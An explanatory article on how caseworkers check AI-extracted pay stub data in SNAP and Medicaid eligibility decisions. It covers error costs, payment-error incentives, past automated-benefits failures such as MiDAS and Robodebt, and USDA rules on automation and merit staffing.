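# Human review of AI-extracted data in public benefits eligibility decisions

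## How a document becomes a benefits decision

In human review of AI-extracted data, a caseworker compares the values that software has read from an applicant's documents with the documents themselves, ideally before the agency relies on those values to decide whether the person qualifies for benefits. The documents include pay stubs, identity cards, and award letters, which are notices from another program, such as Social Security, stating what it pays someone. For decades, a clerk or caseworker typed the figures into the case. Agencies increasingly leave the first reading to software, and whoever runs such a system must decide which values a person still checks and when.

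Most of the evidence comes from two American programs. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) gives low-income households a monthly sum for groceries on a payment card. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much they get, while the federal government has until now paid the full cost of the benefits. About 35.9 million people took part in August 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Medicaid is health insurance for lower-income people, run jointly by the states and the federal government. A wrong figure can change the amount a household receives from SNAP, but in Medicaid it more often determines whether someone has coverage at all.

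### One pay stub, from upload to notice

Suppose a household of three applies for SNAP. Its only earner uploads a phone photo of a pay stub. The stub shows gross pay (pay before deductions) of $614.00 for two weeks and $6,140.00 for the year so far.

The software first classifies the image as a pay stub, a bank statement, a letter or something else. The class determines which values the software looks for, so a mistake here causes errors in the later steps. The software then extracts the values by turning the image into text and finding the value that belongs to each label. For a pay stub, these values, called extracted fields, are the employer, pay date, pay period and gross pay. The software can misread a character, for example reading $614.00 as $814.00. It can also read every character correctly but take the number from the wrong place, recording the year-to-date total of $6,140.00 as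 two weeks' pay.

Many products give each field a confidence score, the software's estimate of how likely the field is to be right. An agency can send low-scoring fields to a person and accept the others without review, but the safety of this approach depends on how accurate the scores are.

In the reading check, a caseworker sees the stub next to the extracted fields and confirms or replaces each one. A replacement is called an override. If the photograph is too blurred to confirm a value, the agency can hold that value back until a worker or the applicant resolves it, which is called a deferral. Otherwise the value goes into the case record with the household's size, rent and other circumstances. The rules engine, a program that encodes the income limits and the benefit formula, then uses the record to calculate a result.

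The determination is the agency's formal decision on that result, which it sends to the household in a notice. A decision to deny, reduce or end benefits is an adverse action, which the person can contest at a hearing. Before ending Medicaid coverage, states must first consider every other basis on which the person might qualify, then give at least 10 days' notice and the right to a fair hearing. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, restated these duties in a letter to state directors, *Implementation of "Eligibility Redeterminations"* (2026).

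In practice, the process is less orderly. U.S. Digital Response, a group that gives governments technical help, studied SNAP work in eight states. Its *SNAP Payment Accuracy Playbook* (2026) reports that workers very commonly use more than a dozen systems, interfaces and manuals to finish one case, and that one worker had over 2,000 assigned tasks. Handovers are also a weak point. *SNAP: Keys to Payment Accuracy* (2024), a guide for state agencies from the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, gives an example of what a state may find when it maps its own process. In the example, a team that receives, uploads and reviews documents does not review them thoroughly because its members think other workers are doing it. Extraction software gives such a team another reason to assume that the documents have already been checked.

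### Reading a document, matching data, applying rules

Extraction takes a value from a document. A data match doesn't use a document; it searches for the person in records held elsewhere, such as employers' wage reports. The rules engine calculates with whatever values the case contains. Because these steps are separate, a reading check can catch only extraction errors. A caseworker can compare the pay stub with the screen and find nothing wrong even if a data match has attached another person's wages to the case or the rules engine still uses last year's income limit.

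CMS requires states to begin each Medicaid renewal by checking the reliable data they already have or can get, and to renew coverage without contacting the person if that data is enough. Otherwise, the state sends a form, filled in as far as possible, and asks for the missing information, including documents where appropriate. The person has at least 30 days to respond. The documents therefore come disproportionately from harder cases, where the databases weren't enough to confirm eligibility.

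Much of what the press calls AI in SNAP analyses data already in the case rather than extracting it from documents. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought or built tools that analyse cases and flag probable errors. These tools may flag an odd income figure, but that does not replace comparing the figure with the pay stub.

Verification means establishing, under the program's rules, that a fact about the applicant is true. A reading check establishes only that the extracted data matches the document. Suppose the earner in the example lost the job a week after the date on the stub. The software reads $614.00 with a high confidence score, and the caseworker looks at the image and confirms the amount. Both have read the stub correctly, but the household has no earnings. Nothing on the stub could show this, so the caseworker would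 have to learn it from an interview, a call to the employer or a termination letter. Until then, the rules engine keeps counting the lost wages. An agency that lets a passed reading check set the case to "income verified" has not checked whether the household still receives that income.

### What one wrong field does

The rules engine works from the extracted data, not the photograph. It treats $814.00 in the gross pay field as the household's pay, and every later step builds on that figure. In SNAP, for example, an agency can convert two-week pay to a monthly figure by multiplying it by 2.15. It then disregards 20% of earnings, subtracts other deductions, and lowers the benefit by 30 cents for each dollar of income that remains.

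| Step | Stub as printed | Stub misread |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay for two weeks | $614.00 | $814.00 |
| Monthly earnings (× 2.15) | $1,320.10 | $1,750.10 |
| After the 20% earnings deduction | $1,056.08 | $1,400.08 |
| Effect on the monthly benefit | none | about $103 too low |

One wrong digit costs the household about $103 a month, or some $619 over a six-month approval period. The loss can be larger if the household gets SNAP's deduction for high housing costs, which shrinks by 50 cents for each extra dollar of income. If the household stays under the deduction's cap, the extra $344 of supposed income reduces the deduction by $172, and the monthly loss rises to about $155.

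The wrong-place error has a worse result, a denial. Treating $6,140.00 as two weeks' pay produces a monthly income of $13,201, far over any SNAP limit for a household of three. An alert caseworker should notice that this number is absurd. The $1,750.10 figure is more dangerous because plenty of applicants earn about that much, so nobody downstream has a reason to reopen the image.

An extraction error in one direction can cause different harms in different programs. A person can meet Medicaid's new work rule by earning at least $580 a month, according to Money Talks News' *Medicaid Work Requirements Hit 43 States by Jan. 1*. If a state uses the same extracted income field for both SNAP and Medicaid, a slipped decimal point that turns $614.00 into $61.40 makes the SNAP benefit too high and makes the earner appear to have failed the Medicaid work rule.

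### Why states are adopting these tools now

Much of the current urgency comes from H.R. 1, the budget law also called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. It creates more work for Medicaid agencies and attaches a financial cost to mistakes in SNAP.

Most adults covered through Medicaid's expansion to more low-income adults will come up for renewal every six months instead of every twelve, starting with renewals scheduled on or after January 1, 2027. In a CMS example, the state opens the first renewal three months after coverage begins. If a state can use its databases to complete 70 of every 100 renewals, the number that need a form or a document will rise from 30 to 60 a year.

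Many of the same adults must also show 80 hours a month of work or volunteering, or at least half-time study, unless an exception applies. The rule covers 44 states, counting the District of Columbia, according to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*. In November 2026, CMS told states that they may wait until July 1, 2027 before denying or removing anyone for not meeting the requirement. The delay does little to reduce the workload, because states must still determine who complies from January, according to Boston 25 News's *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people*. Federal officials are pushing states to verify as much as possible by matching data. Where the data fall short, pay stubs are an obvious form of proof. State agencies are already spending millions on eligibility systems and verification tools for the deadline, according to Governing's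 *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026).

In SNAP, the pressure comes from the payment error rate, the federal measure of over- and underpayments as a share of benefits paid. Each month, reviewers sample households that receive benefits and check whether each got the right amount. A discrepancy counts only if it exceeds a tolerance, which a Kentucky official put at $58 in K105's *Feds will fully cover Kentucky SNAP benefits into 2028 fiscal year*. The $103 monthly discrepancy from the misread stub above would count. The rate adds underpayments to overpayments instead of subtracting them. USDA (2026) announced in June that the national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, down slightly from 10.93% the year before. The rate does not measure fraud, as USDA (2025) notes.

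From October 1, 2027, the start of fiscal 2028, a state with a rate of 6% or more must generally pay part of the benefits itself. For that first year, a state may use its fiscal 2025 or 2026 rate. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that wants Congress to repeal the cost share, sorted the states by their 2025 rates in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*.

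| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Where states stood in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 states and the US Virgin Islands |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | 6 states |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | 16 states |
| 10% to below 13.33% | 15% | 13 states and Guam |
| 13.33% or more | 15%, after a delay | 6 states and the District of Columbia |

The delay in the last row lasts until fiscal 2029 for a state that reached 13.33% in fiscal 2025, and until fiscal 2030 for a state that reaches it in fiscal 2026. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimates that Florida's 12.97% rate for 2025 would cost the state about $900 million in fiscal 2028. *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (WLRN, 2026) reports that the state's unofficial rate for fiscal 2026 had climbed to 14.61% through May. If the final figure stays that high, the worse error rate would, oddly, postpone the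 bill by two years. The dates do not support WLRN's presentation of the rise as a sign that the state's $4 million machine-learning project has backfired, because the agency signed its contract on September 11, 2026, months after the period the figures cover.

The rate also sorts states imprecisely because it comes from a sample. Brookings calculated in August 2026 that the 95% confidence interval for a typical state spans about 4.4 percentage points, more than twice the width of the 5% and 10% bands, so a state can improve its document reading and still land in a worse band by chance. Nebraska owes nothing at 5.90%, but would owe money if its rate were a tenth of a point higher.

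The schedule may change. In the autumn 2026 farm bill talks, the Republican chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee proposed a one-year delay and its senior Democrat proposed at least two years, according to IBTimes UK's *I Could Lose My Market*. *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (Boccia and Turman, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Congress should refuse because a delay would let high-error states keep billing federal taxpayers for improper benefits. The federal share of SNAP's administrative costs also fell from 50% to 25% at the start of fiscal 2027, according to a USDA memorandum to state agencies, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026). States therefore have to find more money for the caseworkers who would do the checking just as errors become expensive, which makes software that promises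 to save labour attractive.

The error rate leaves out wrongful denials because its sample contains only households that receive benefits. Federal rules provide for measuring those mistakes separately, but that measure does not affect the state's share of benefit costs. Consider a household entitled to $500 a month in a state that pays 15%. If the agency pays the household $620, the error counts and the state covers part of the excess. If the agency wrongly denies the household, the state saves $75 a month and its error rate does not change. A state can lower its rate by improving accuracy, as New Jersey did when it cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year. But it can also lower the rate by asking for more proof and refusing anyone who fails to supply it, which is quicker than training staff.

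Some states appear to have done this. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, Arizona for a time denied applicants who could not document who lived in their home, even when nothing in the case gave reason for doubt, and its SNAP rolls fell by more than half in ten months. Nationally, about 5.5 million people left the program in the year after the law passed, including some 2 million children, whom the new eligibility restrictions did not target. *SNAP Participation Losses Far Exceed CBO's Estimates*, another Center analysis, republished under that title by Truthout, reports these national figures and names the coming cost share as the most likely reason the drop exceeded forecasts. That explanation is inferred from timing, and overstretched offices could produce much of the same pattern unintentionally, since the same law widened SNAP's work requirement and Arizona had recently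 laid off hundreds of eligibility workers.

The incentive still affects document review through cases where the review is never finished. If a photographed stub is too blurred to read, the worker defers the value and asks for a better picture. If none arrives in time and the agency denies the application, the denial does not count toward the payment error rate, even if the household was eligible.

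## Failures that led to demands for human review

The case for having a person check automated benefits decisions rests largely on a few systems that went badly wrong. Those in Michigan, Australia, Indiana and Tennessee are worth studying because each led to court rulings or a public inquiry. Their failures were mainly in data matching, calculation rules, document handling and notices, not in AI that read documents, so they provide little evidence of how often extraction software makes mistakes. They are better evidence of what happens when nobody checks a wrong value before the agency acts and, in Tennessee, when somebody checks it and still gets it wrong.

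### Michigan: a mismatch becomes a fraud finding

Unemployment insurance pays people for a limited time after they lose a job. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes MiDAS as software developed to search for discrepancies in recipients' records. The agency wanted to automate as many decisions in the claims process as possible, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Justia's summary of one of the lawsuits that followed.

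MiDAS created some of the discrepancies itself by averaging a person's income instead of using individual paychecks, which could place wages in weeks when the person had no work. It also flagged any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud, according to *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (Daily Press). The person then had 10 days to respond.

According to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of a federal appeals court ruling, MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire without explaining why it had flagged the claim. If the person selected any affirmative answer, or did not reply, the system entered a fraud finding that no employee reviewed. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment. Someone accused of wrongly collecting $3,000 would owe $15,000 before interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and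 tax refunds.

In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court recounts what happened to two claimants. Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible and had deliberately misled it, and it demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It did not declare its findings void until that September, after reviewing the information he had sent, and it later returned the money. Teddy Broe did not protest at first because, he later explained, the agency had sent its messages to an online account he no longer opened after his benefits ended.

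Bauserman's evidence got a proper review about ten months after the finding. A worker could have done the same review at the start by asking the employer what it had paid him for each week he claimed benefits. The accusation of fraud also needed a separate judgment, because a mismatch in wage records may show an overpayment but cannot show that the person lied.

Daily Press reports that Michigan's Auditor General later reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraudulent and found that 93% did not involve fraud. Some of those people may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, so the figure measures false accusations of fraud, not false debts. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a lower rate, from a review of about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. The agency said it had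 reversed about 47.5% of the cases reviewed so far that year.

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. A federal settlement then made its new practices binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In Bauserman's case, the state Supreme Court held in 2022 that people could seek money from the state for the alleged violation of their rights, but it did not decide whether the allegations were true. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

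That settlement covered about 3,000 people, although Daily Press cites reporting that the agency accused more than 40,000 in the system's first two years. The gap is partly due to a 2019 ruling that limited the class to people from whom the state first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, a restriction described in the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). More than 1,000 of the accused declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*.

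### Australia: the right annual income in the wrong fortnights

Australia made the averaging mistake on a larger scale. In 2015 its Department of Human Services began a scheme, now called Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, or two-week period. The department spread a person's income for the tax year evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. It treated the difference as evidence of a debt.

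A person who earns $1,500 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13 earns $19,500 a year, an average of $750 a fortnight. To see how averaging produces a debt, suppose a simplified benefit pays up to $550 a fortnight, ignores the first $150 of earnings and falls by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

| Amount per fortnight | 13 fortnights without work | 13 fortnights with work |
|---|---|---|
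| Actual earnings | $0 | $1,500 |
| Averaged earnings | $750 | $750 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $550 | $0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $190 | $190 |

The person claims benefits only while out of work, accurately reports zero earnings and correctly receives 13 fortnightly payments of $550, or $7,150 in total. Based on averaged earnings, each payment would have been $190, so the calculation produces a false debt of $360 per fortnight, or $4,680 in total. Averaging also halves the person's earnings in the fortnights they worked, but they claimed no benefits then, so nothing offsets the debt.

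The person would have a false debt even if they stayed on benefits all year. Based on actual earnings, they would be due $7,150, all of it for the fortnights without work. Averaging would allow $190 in each of the 26 fortnights, or $4,940, creating a false debt of $2,210. Averaging is safe only if earnings are steady. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging is a particular problem for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

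The government set up the Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, in August 2022. Its *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the scheme's use of averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income. The final report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

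The annual income could be accurate and still produce a false debt. An employee asked only to compare it with the tax record would have found a match and approved the debt. Catching the error required checking a payslip or payroll record that showed what the person had earned in each fortnight of benefits. Holmes described averaging without other evidence as a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Document-reading software can create the same problem if it records a correct total against the wrong pay period. A reviewer therefore has to check the dates as well as the amount.

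Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to government decisions, ruled against averaging in numerous first-level cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was also under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The department still continued it for almost three more years. Human review could correct an individual debt, but the same rule kept producing false debts for other people.

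### Indiana: "failure to cooperate"

Indiana's Family and Social Services Administration used a privatized, automated system to process Medicaid, food stamps and Temporary Assistance to Needy Families, a cash program. Applicants had an interview, and Form 2032 listed the proof they had to provide. If proof was missing, the agency could deny the application or end existing benefits. Its notices gave coded reasons such as "failure to cooperate", without the facts of the individual case, according to Midpage's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012).

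A code like that does not show where the process failed. The applicant may never have sent a pay stub, or the agency may have received it and lost it, left it unprocessed or attached it to someone else's case. The notice would look the same each time, so an applicant who had sent everything would not know which document to send again or what to dispute at a hearing.

In March 2012, the Indiana Supreme Court held that the notices did not explain enough. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the court also held that the agency could deny food stamps to an applicant who failed to cooperate in the eligibility process. The state could therefore still deny people over missing proof as long as it explained the denial properly. Because the ruling concerns notices, it does not show how many documents Indiana lost or failed to process.

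Before denying an application, a worker should compare the items listed on Form 2032 with everything the applicant has sent, including scans that have not been processed or attached to a case. If an item is missing, the notice should name it. Software that classifies documents makes this check more important. If it files a pay stub as a bank statement, the case can appear to contain no proof of income even though the agency has the stub. A worker who checks only the extracted fields would miss the mistake, because the software extracted no pay information from the stub.

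### Tennessee: wrong case data, with workers involved

Tennessee provides the most detailed record, because a federal judge heard five days of evidence in November 2023 and published findings on individual cases. TennCare, the state's Medicaid program, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it launched the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), built by the consulting firm Deloitte. TEDS applies rules to the data in a case and can decide eligibility overnight without a person's involvement. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in A.M.C. v. Smith, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, describes how several kinds of wrong data led to people losing coverage.

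TEDS had the correct income for Michael Hill but the wrong eligibility category. He qualified as a "disabled adult child", a category for certain people who became disabled before age 22 and later lost Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit. The rules for that category exclude Social Security income. When TennCare moved his records into TEDS, however, he ended up in a category that excludes only certain cost-of-living increases. TEDS therefore counted too much of his income, found him over the limit and began ending his coverage. His sister appealed in May 2019, but TennCare did not restore him to the right category until April 2020. To catch the error, someone had to check why he had originally qualified and whether that reason still applied, because comparing his income with an award letter would not have revealed it.

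DiJuana Davis lost coverage because TennCare's old system had given her family and another family the same case number, and the transfer to TEDS merged them into one household. TennCare then sent her mail to the wrong address. When she did not answer letters she had never received, TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children. She found out when she called three days later, and she could not have a surgery that TennCare had already approved. TennCare could not identify everyone it had put in the wrong household, and it relied on those people to appeal or apply again. Comparing names and addresses before and after the transfer could have found the merged families. Failing that, a worker should have checked her address before TEDS ended the family's coverage over unanswered letters.

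TennCare ended Carlissa Caudill's coverage without accounting for her SSI, which should have qualified her automatically. The questionnaire it had sent her did not ask about SSI. Caudill, who had advanced lung disease, went without coverage from September 6 to November 6, 2019. TennCare later restored her coverage retroactively, but she had already avoided care because she had no other way to pay for it. In 2020, prompted by cases like hers, TennCare began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person's SSI had stopped before using that information to deny coverage. This check verifies the data at its source, which reviewing the data in TEDS again could not have done.

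Employees handling cases also made mistakes. In May 2023, a worker concluded that Patrick Guyton did not belong in the disabled adult child category because the marker for it was missing from the usual place in TEDS. A TennCare director testified that the worker should have looked elsewhere in the system. Guyton's mother then wrote on a response form that he was eligible and attached his approved care plan, but TennCare overlooked that too. Three months later, another worker mistakenly ended coverage, without sending a notice, for Curtis Amos, who is paralysed and needs 11 hours of nursing a day. His lawyers discovered this when they checked his online account.

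TennCare argued that TEDS had been designed to consider every category, and that the mistakes came from inaccurate data, worker error or other defects. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee rejected the distinction, holding that errors by TEDS and by workers were both TennCare's errors. It found that TennCare had known about the faults and been slow to fix them, and ruled that the agency had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. TennCare had also assured people in its notices that it had considered the facts and different kinds of coverage, even when TEDS could not reliably do so. More than 179,000 people received notices whose only legal citation was to a 95-page set of rules.

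Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 on-time appeals about coverage that had been ended or rechecked. It resolved 74,629 of them, or 84%, in the person's favour without a hearing. That share is not an error rate for TEDS, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and some appeals may have succeeded because the person supplied a missing document. Of the 6,706 appeals that went to a hearing, 3,206 took more than 90 days to get one. TennCare also closed some appeals that it thought raised no valid dispute about the facts, a policy that the court found unlawful. Caudill lost her coverage when TennCare closed her first appeal in this way.

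The ruling held TennCare liable but did not settle what the agency must do in response. The following month, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee clarified in its *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) that the decision was neither final nor open to appeal. According to the Tennessee Justice Center, which represented the plaintiffs, the court ordered the two sides to mediate, with a hearing on remedies if mediation failed. The plaintiffs also lost on some points. For example, the court did not accept that every notice must explain why a person fails to qualify under each of more than 40 categories.

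### Harm from misread documents

The closest thing to an extraction error in the Tennessee findings involved Andrea Riley, whose son never lost coverage. When she entered his working hours on TennCare's website, the site put a dollar sign in front of the number. He worked 14 hours a week, and she worried that TennCare would think he earned $14 an hour. The number was right but its meaning had changed, as happens when software puts a year-to-date total in the field for two weeks' pay.

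The public debate has moved to tools that do read documents. In 2026, Michigan officials told state senators about new AI checks on SNAP cases and software that enters information from pay stubs. Critics immediately brought up MiDAS. The Daily Press and Michigan Public articles describe their concerns, but neither identifies an applicant who lost benefits because software misread a document.

That offers little reassurance, because this kind of harm is hard to see from outside. The household whose $614.00 stub becomes $814.00 would receive about $103 less each month, and would have no reason to suspect the software unless the notice listed the income figure and someone compared it with the stub. Even a successful appeal might correct the amount without recording how the wrong figure got into the case. Complaints and lawsuits are therefore poor guides to how often this happens. An agency could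 find out more by sampling its decisions, including denials, and comparing the original documents with the values it used.

Phil Mayer, a lawyer at the civil liberties group ACLU of Michigan, has asked the state for evidence that its case-review tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language. Michele Gilman, a University of Baltimore law professor cited in the Daily Press article, also wants human review, but says reviewers must understand the limits of these systems so that they don't defer to them too readily.

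## What law and official guidance require

Neither the federal SNAP statute nor the regulation on SNAP staffing requires a person to confirm each extracted field. They specify who must decide a case, and the statute requires the agency to verify income, but neither specifies how a figure gets from the pay stub into the case record. A state would not clearly violate either text if it let software fill in the gross pay field and had a caseworker approve the case without opening the image of the pay stub.

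The other relevant documents differ in how far they bind states. Statutes and regulations are binding. A federal agency's conditions of approval are binding in practice, because a state that ignores them can lose federal money or have to undo its changes. Guidance and industry guides are voluntary unless a contract or a state policy adopts them. USDA's memos are hard to classify because they say what states "must" do, but their footer says that guidance lacks the force of law unless a statute expressly authorizes it or a contract incorporates it.

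### Who must decide a SNAP case

Section 11(e)(6)(B) of the Food and Nutrition Act, in the U.S. Code's *Administration* section, allows only public employees hired under a state merit system to certify a SNAP household, meaning to find it eligible for a set period. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Program administration and personnel requirements* adds that the state's own merit employees must conduct the interviews, and it bars volunteers and other outsiders from interviewing or certifying applicants. There are exceptions for some households that receive SSI, for rural Alaska and for disaster victims. USDA issued the regulation in 1978 and last amended it in 2000, so the agency had little reason to consider software that reads pay stubs.

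The Act allows automation, but a state must notify USDA if it substantially increases its reliance on automated systems for work that merit personnel used to do. The state must also collect whatever information USDA requires to find and correct any harm to households' access or to the program's integrity.

The U.S. Code also requires a state to restore benefits promptly, within limits set elsewhere in the Act, when it learns from its own reviews or any other source that it has wrongly denied, ended or underpaid them. If the state's own practices broke program rules and caused the error, it must also take steps to prevent a repeat. The household whose $614.00 stub was misread as $814.00 would have its benefits restored only if someone discovered the error.

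The closest thing to a rule for individual data fields comes from guidance about contractors. *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, divides SNAP work between merit and non-merit staff. The agency, which oversees SNAP, became the Food and Nutrition Administration on June 1, 2026, according to a notice on its website, but its earlier memos still carry the old name. The division applies to a pay stub as follows.

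| Task | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Scan the stub into the document system | Non-merit staff, once the state has notified USDA |
| Run a wage data match and leave an alert for a caseworker | Non-merit staff, once the state has notified USDA |
| Help the household obtain a missing stub | Non-merit staff, if USDA approves |
| Decide whether the household has sent everything needed | Merit personnel |
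| Enter pay in a field that could affect eligibility or the benefit | Merit personnel |
| Interview the household and decide the case | Merit personnel |

A contractor may therefore scan the stub but may not type $614.00 into the gross pay field. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service explains that using contractors and other non-merit staff in certification led to systemic failures in the past. Too many people handled each case, many workers knew too little about the program, and the results included large federal losses and harm to many applicants.

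The guidance concerns people and doesn't settle whether software may enter the same figure. The reason for the restriction applies to both, since a wrong value in that field changes the benefit regardless of who or what entered it. A cautious state would keep values extracted by software out of the eligibility fields until a merit employee confirms them. This would respect the division of work described above, but no federal SNAP text cited here requires it.

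### When software needs USDA's approval

USDA first issued guidance on SNAP automation on January 10, 2024, according to the American Public Human Services Association's *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024). The USDA Food and Nutrition Service issued a revised version, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), on February 24, 2025. The revision lets states introduce some tools after notifying USDA but requires prior approval for others, including AI.

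States only need to notify USDA before using many bots, which follow fixed rules to perform set tasks in an existing system. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service reasons that bots, by themselves, differ little from the more sophisticated functions already built into many states' eligibility systems. Under the agency's 2024 guidance, states must send notice of a major change at least 120 days before making it. They don't have to wait for USDA to acknowledge the notice, but if USDA finds that a change broke the rules, the state may have to reverse it and may lose federal funds.

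The memo lists tools that USDA has already acknowledged as major changes. One is Kentucky's optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of text into characters. Kentucky uses it to scan and upload documents, which a merit worker then assigns to a case. This use differs from extracting a household's pay and entering it in the income field. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set. Software that estimates a field's most likely value and gives the estimate a confidence score fits that definition.

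States also need approval for any other advanced automation that the memo does not mention, so calling a product ordinary OCR would do little to help a vendor avoid the approval process. A state that plans to extract pay data from pay stubs should therefore expect to submit a request. The left column below lists what the request must contain, and the right column suggests what that could mean for software that reads pay stubs.

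| Required content | Possible answer for software that reads pay stubs |
|---|---|
| How the design and use of the tool reduce potential bias | Error rates for handwritten stubs, poor photographs and documents in other languages |
| Effect on access to the program | What happens to an applicant whose stub the software can't read |
| Effect on the duties of merit personnel | Which fields an employee confirms, and at what point |
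| Effect on system security | Who can change an extracted field |
| Effect on equitable administration | Whether some groups of applicants face more delays or requests for proof |
| Effect on privacy | Where the vendor stores the images and who can see them |
| How the state will audit individual actions by the tool to support an appeal | A way to find the image and the value the software took from it |
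| How the state will monitor continuing accuracy and equity | Regular samples of cases that staff compare with the documents |

The memo sets no minimum accuracy and does not prescribe a check of the extracted data. A state could propose that merit employees confirm every field that affects the benefit, or that high-scoring fields be accepted without review, and USDA would have to judge the plan. If USDA approves a request that promises full review, that promise matters more than the memo's general wording. An assessment of a state's process therefore needs to cover the request and the approval letter as well as the national guidance.

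USDA's legal basis for requiring approval is open to argument. The Act requires states to notify USDA of major changes. With some exceptions, it also bars USDA from requiring advance approval of a state's "methods of administration" when it approves the state's plan of operation. The memo cites regulations for its notice and waiver procedures but none for its rule on AI. A state could argue that the Act requires it only to notify USDA, not to ask permission. USDA could answer that the bar covers only the approval of state plans, and that USDA must ensure new tools comply with the rest of the Act. Few states are likely to challenge the requirement while they depend on USDA for administrative funding and face new charges for payment errors.

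USDA's rules do not require a person to approve every adverse action. In Texas, a bot compares the eligibility system with official death records. When a perfect match shows that the only member of a household has died, the bot updates the case to send the notice of adverse action. USDA acknowledged this as a major change that required only notification.

A state needs a waiver as well as approval if an unlisted tool would apply a policy outside SNAP's regulations. If the policy would conflict with the Act itself, the state needs a demonstration project, which must be thoroughly evaluated and add no cost to the federal government. Letting software certify new applicants without a merit employee would probably require a demonstration project.

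### Contractors as the human reviewers

USDA may soon allow states to use non-merit staff for certification. In its May 14, 2026 memo *Merit Personnel and Waivers*, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service invited states to propose demonstration projects that do this, while it reviewed how the merit rule interacts with guidance from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In March 2025, OPM advised states that they may choose their own staffing methods unless another statute or regulation requires a specific one.

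The argument over using contractors is circular. The Food and Nutrition Act ties its merit rule to current merit-system standards or any that OPM later prescribes, so a state that wants to use contractors can argue that OPM has now relaxed the standard to which the Act refers. An opponent can reply that the Act is one of the specific requirements that OPM excepted. USDA's regulation separately bars outsiders from certifying applicants, so even under a new reading of the Act, USDA would still have to amend or waive the regulation.

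From 2005, USDA approved a small number of pilots, mostly for elderly applicants, that let people other than merit employees conduct interviews, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Demonstration Authority Required for Non-Merit Employee Interview Projects* (2008). Specially trained interviewers, generally employees or volunteers of community organizations, also reviewed applications and gathered documents. A merit employee contacted the household only if something remained unclear or questionable. In 2008 USDA concluded that these interviews required a waiver of the law itself, so it moved the projects to its demonstration authority, which meant evaluating their effects on payment accuracy, access and customer service.

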